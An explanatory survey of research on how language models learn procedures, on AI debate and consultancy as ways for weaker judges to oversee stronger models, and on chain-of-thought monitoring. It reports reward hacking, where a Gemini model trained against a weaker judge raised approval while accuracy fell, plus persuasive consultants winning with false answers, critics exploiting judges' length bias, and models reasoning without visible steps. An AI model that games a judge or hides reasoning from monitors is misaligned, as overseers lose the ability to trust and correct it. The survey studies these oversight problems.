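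Evidence from larger models is mixed. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters learn to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting the fine-tuning examples estimated to be influential, or counting them double, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted. Rewriting the responses in those examples changed the models' behaviour much more than rewriting random ones, so the estimates had still found examples that mattered.

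Another reason for caution is that, in the 2024 study, the two Command R models' document scores for the same question had an average correlation of only 0.02. According to the blog post, this means the two models learn very different things from the same documents. Noise in the scores could also explain the low correlation, although six of the documents explaining slopes ranked in the top 100 for both models. The broad contrast between facts and reasoning is better supported than any claim that a particular document caused a particular answer.

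### Teaching a procedure by describing it

Influence rankings work backwards from a finished model. A more direct test is to add a description of a procedure to the training data and see whether the model can then carry it out. Cook and colleagues, with Ruis as last author, did this in *Programming by Backprop* (2025, revised 2026).

They generated short Python functions that do arithmetic on a whole number. Because the functions were new, the models could not run any of them by name beforehand. Training then had two stages:

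1. The model saw the code of 100 functions, along with worked examples of running them.
2. It saw the code of 100 other functions, with no examples.

In the test, the model had to run the second set of functions on given inputs without seeing their code. Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, got 37% right. Training on either stage alone gave low or negligible accuracy. The model therefore had to learn how code relates to behaviour before it could run functions whose code it had only read.

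Models were also trained in the reverse order. They first read the code of all the functions, then practised running only some of them. This improved their performance on the unpractised functions too, particularly when the practice used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, rather than imitation of worked solutions.

After the first stage, training on the code of a function worked about as well as training on up to 100 examples of running it. This comparison doesn't count the training in the first stage, which would be worthwhile only for someone with many functions to teach. Code worked better than an equivalent description in English, though by less for larger models. Models could sometimes give the result without writing out any steps. This is an instance of latent reasoning, whose limits Xu, Jettkant and Ruis studied in *The Depth Ceiling*.

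Descriptions can also correct for unbalanced examples. When GPT-4o was trained on examples of three altered ciphers that favoured common letter shifts, it did worse on uncommon ones. Training on the ciphers' code made accuracy more even across shifts, and combining the code with the examples worked best. Cook and colleagues see a safety risk in this ability to learn from descriptions, because instructions in the training data could produce behaviour nobody intended.

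These experiments make the 2024 interpretation more plausible. They show that a model can learn a procedure from its description alone if other training has taught it what such descriptions mean. Pretraining data probably include both kinds of material, since the web contains formulas and examples of people using them. But the learning was unreliable, and models did better when the code was in the prompt. The experiments also used fine-tuning with carefully arranged data and 20 different phrasings of the prompts that introduced the code, so they do not show how often models learn this way in ordinary pretraining.

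Ruis's conclusion allows for some retrieval. In the blog post, she expects models to memorise answers that occur too often in their training data, and writes that their reasoning still depends on the statistics of that data. The 2024 study shows at most that models can use procedures for some simple mathematics.

It also does not cover models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which may develop methods that no pretraining document describes. AI systems have since proved open mathematical conjectures. These results are strong evidence of ability, because a model can't recall a complete proof that nobody had written. But they do not show how much of each proof came from remembered steps and how much from general procedures.

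## Can a less informed judge check a more capable model?

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but most other answers need a person or another model to judge them. Judging becomes harder when the model giving the answer knows more than the judge. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to address this. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge chooses between them. The researchers hoped that each debater would expose the other's errors, making a true answer easier to defend than a false one.

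Their first experiment used pictures, because language models were still too weak to argue. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, one model argued that an image showed a 5 and the other that it showed a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge named the digit correctly 89% of the time, compared with 59% when it saw random pixels.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried the idea with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Ruis is the fourth of the paper's ten authors. Akbir Khan led the project and, according to the paper, Ruis advised on the research and led the writing.

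### A story that only the debaters can read

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The team used its science-fiction stories, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot. The judge sees a question with two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers found most tempting. The team kept only questions that all readers with unlimited time answered correctly, but that fewer than half of readers given 45 seconds with the text did.

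A debate lasts three rounds. In each round, the debaters write up to 150 words each, having seen only the earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and a program marks a quotation as verified if it matches the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

The team compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The consultant gets 300 words a round, so the judge has as much to read as in a debate. Since the judge can't know whether the consultant is defending the right answer, the team averaged the results across right and wrong assigned answers.

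| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story. The human figures for consultancy and debate come from 953 judgements by 21 judges on 47 questions. The human no-help figure comes from a separate run of 480 judgements on 24 questions. Letting the human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to their accuracy.

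Khan and colleagues also read every transcript in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the right answer chose its quotations badly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant who was avoiding it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to present that evidence.

### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

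People overseeing a model that knows more than they do won't have the right answers to test it against. The team therefore measured debating skill without an answer key, using the win rate, which is how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides. If model A wins 80% of the debates before the swap and 40% after it, its average win rate is 60%, and it counts as the more persuasive debater.

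To compare many debaters, the team converted win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The ratings are chosen so that, as nearly as possible,

*A's win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).*

If the two ratings are equal, the predicted win rate is 50%. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. 10 to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so A's predicted win rate is 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%.

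The researchers needed debaters of varying skill and created them mainly through best-of-N sampling. The debater writes N versions of its argument, and another model, which hasn't seen the story, picks the one it finds most convincing. Twenty debaters, built from four language models, each played four opponents. Claude 2.1 without selection was assigned a rating of zero. The version of GPT-4-Turbo that people later judged, which used the pick from 16 arguments, had a rating of 141, so the rating formula predicts that it would win 69% of debates against that version of Claude.

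### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

A debater gains as many points by winning with a false answer as with a true one, so higher ratings need not mean more accurate judges. The team therefore gave each model two further ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect ones. When two copies of a model debate, one of them always has the correct answer, and the judge's accuracy is that copy's win rate. This win rate depends on the gap between the model's two ratings. If the rating for correct answers is 100 points higher, the formula gives an accuracy of 64%, and if it is 200 points higher, 76%.

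The gap was wider for more persuasive models. The team then had copies of each model debate 400 new questions, and judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This held for three model judges. The stronger debaters also used longer quotations and more verified ones, which probably helps the side the text supports.

Consultancy showed the opposite trend. Suppose a consultant convinces the judge 90% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The judge is then correct in 90% of the first cases and 60% of the second, or 75% on average. If better arguments raise the consultant's rates to 95% and 60%, the judge's accuracy falls to 67.5%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would fall to 50%.

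In the experiments, selecting persuasive arguments helped consultants defending false answers more than those defending true ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on human preferences had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room to improve at defending false ones. Debaters had the same training but showed the opposite pattern, most likely because they faced an opponent.

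### How much depended on the hidden story?

The judge in these experiments could be as capable as the debaters and differ only in not having read the story. Future models may instead have the advantage of reasoning better than their judges. "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Irving asked in Quanta Magazine.

According to the paper's appendix, debate failed when there was no hidden text. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2 gained nothing from judging debates between the more capable GPT-4 models. On a set of very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively.

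The quotation tool also contributed to the judges' accuracy. Model judges were less accurate when they saw arguments without quotations. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations, which suggests that much of the benefit came from showing the judge parts of the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was true. They also note that their models had been trained to be honest and sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer, so it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

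When the authors announced the paper online, one commenter said the abstract overstated the result by claiming that debate "consistently helps" without limiting the claim to one dataset and to debaters with extra information. The authors agreed to add caveats, pointed to the failures in the appendix, and agreed that debate needed testing in other domains. The published abstract names the QuALITY task. Another reader wanted the title to say that persuasive debaters "led" to truthful answers in these experiments, since "leads" sounds like a general law. That change seems right, because debate succeeded only in a narrow setting.

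### Replications and new tasks

Fleming reproduced the original result in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, running the original code on 40 questions with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and no selection of arguments. The judge scored 40% alone and 82.5% with debate. With consultants it scored 97.5% when they were right and 32.5% when they were wrong, an average of 65%. (Fleming gives the average as 57.5%, which doesn't match the counts in the same table.) Forty questions are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used QuALITY, but trained the debaters to win.

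Results are less consistent when the judge can see everything the debaters see. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had models write programs or solve logic puzzles and asked a weaker model whether each answer was correct. In their version of debate, a critic reads the answer and may agree with it. In their version of consultancy, the model that gave the answer defends it without a critic.

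Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct and incorrect answers. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong answers, and the critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. This would explain why GPT-4 did not benefit from judging its own debates in 2024. But Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and that their findings may not apply to debates with assigned sides.

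People's existing beliefs are a further complication. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, using judges who disagreed strongly beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific topics and recorded what 507 people believed before they read anything. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the accuracy of individual judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was still not far above guessing.

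Most model judges in the same study did not improve by a comparable amount. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Does debate survive training?

Choosing the best of 16 arguments puts much less pressure on a judge than training does, because a model in training can keep learning what fools the judge, a problem called reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate under that pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

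They then trained the model to play a critic as well, rewarding it for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The gain at the peak is small, but without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training, so avoiding the later decline matters more.

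It worked only after the team limited the length of the critic's responses. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Khan and colleagues had found the same bias in 2024 and also imposed word limits. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

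### Can model judges rank other models?

Elo ratings assume that a judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline model.

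When GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from three models, its preferences were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) on 4–8% of the instructions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23%. This was partly because the judges favoured responses based on their position in the prompt, but GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes inconsistent even when the order made no difference.

These circles disappeared when the team averaged over all the instructions, but smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. Such differences are enough to reorder closely ranked models. When the team ranked 20 models using each in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same place throughout.

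To fix this, they compared every model with every other and fit ratings to all the results. This modestly raised the rank correlation with human preferences, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The 2024 debate tournament had already used varied opponents and shown the judge both orders, so its broad trend is fairly reliable. The exact ranking of closely matched debaters is less reliable because each faced only four others.

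Giving judges explicit criteria may also help, though studies differ on how much. Xu, Ruis and their co-authors found that a checklist reduced inconsistency only slightly, whereas *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a substantial improvement when judges first wrote out their own criteria.

### Reading the chain of thought

Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, but this helps only if the model does its difficult reasoning there. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu and colleagues measured how far models can plan without writing any steps.

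The task uses a star graph, in which branches of equal length spread from a central node. The model receives the connections and the last node of one branch, and must output that branch's first node after the center. If the branches are A–B–C–D and A–E–F–G and the target is G, the model has to trace G back to F and then to E. Longer branches require more steps.

A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve graphs of depth three, and fine-tuned GPT-4o reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in its prompt, although fine-tuning might have taken it further. When models learned to write the steps out, they solved graphs of depth twenty, the deepest the team tried.

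Xu and colleagues take this as cautious support for monitoring, because models with such limits would have to write out complex reasoning. But the limits apply to finding a strategy from final answers alone. After fine-tuning at depth five, models could handle depths of up to eight. In earlier work, small transformers reached a depth of at least fifteen after practising on a mixture of easy and hard graphs.

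In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Both findings can be true, since a hard problem doesn't always need many consecutive steps. But the Institute's finding makes it risky to assume that a model will write down the reasoning an overseer needs to see.
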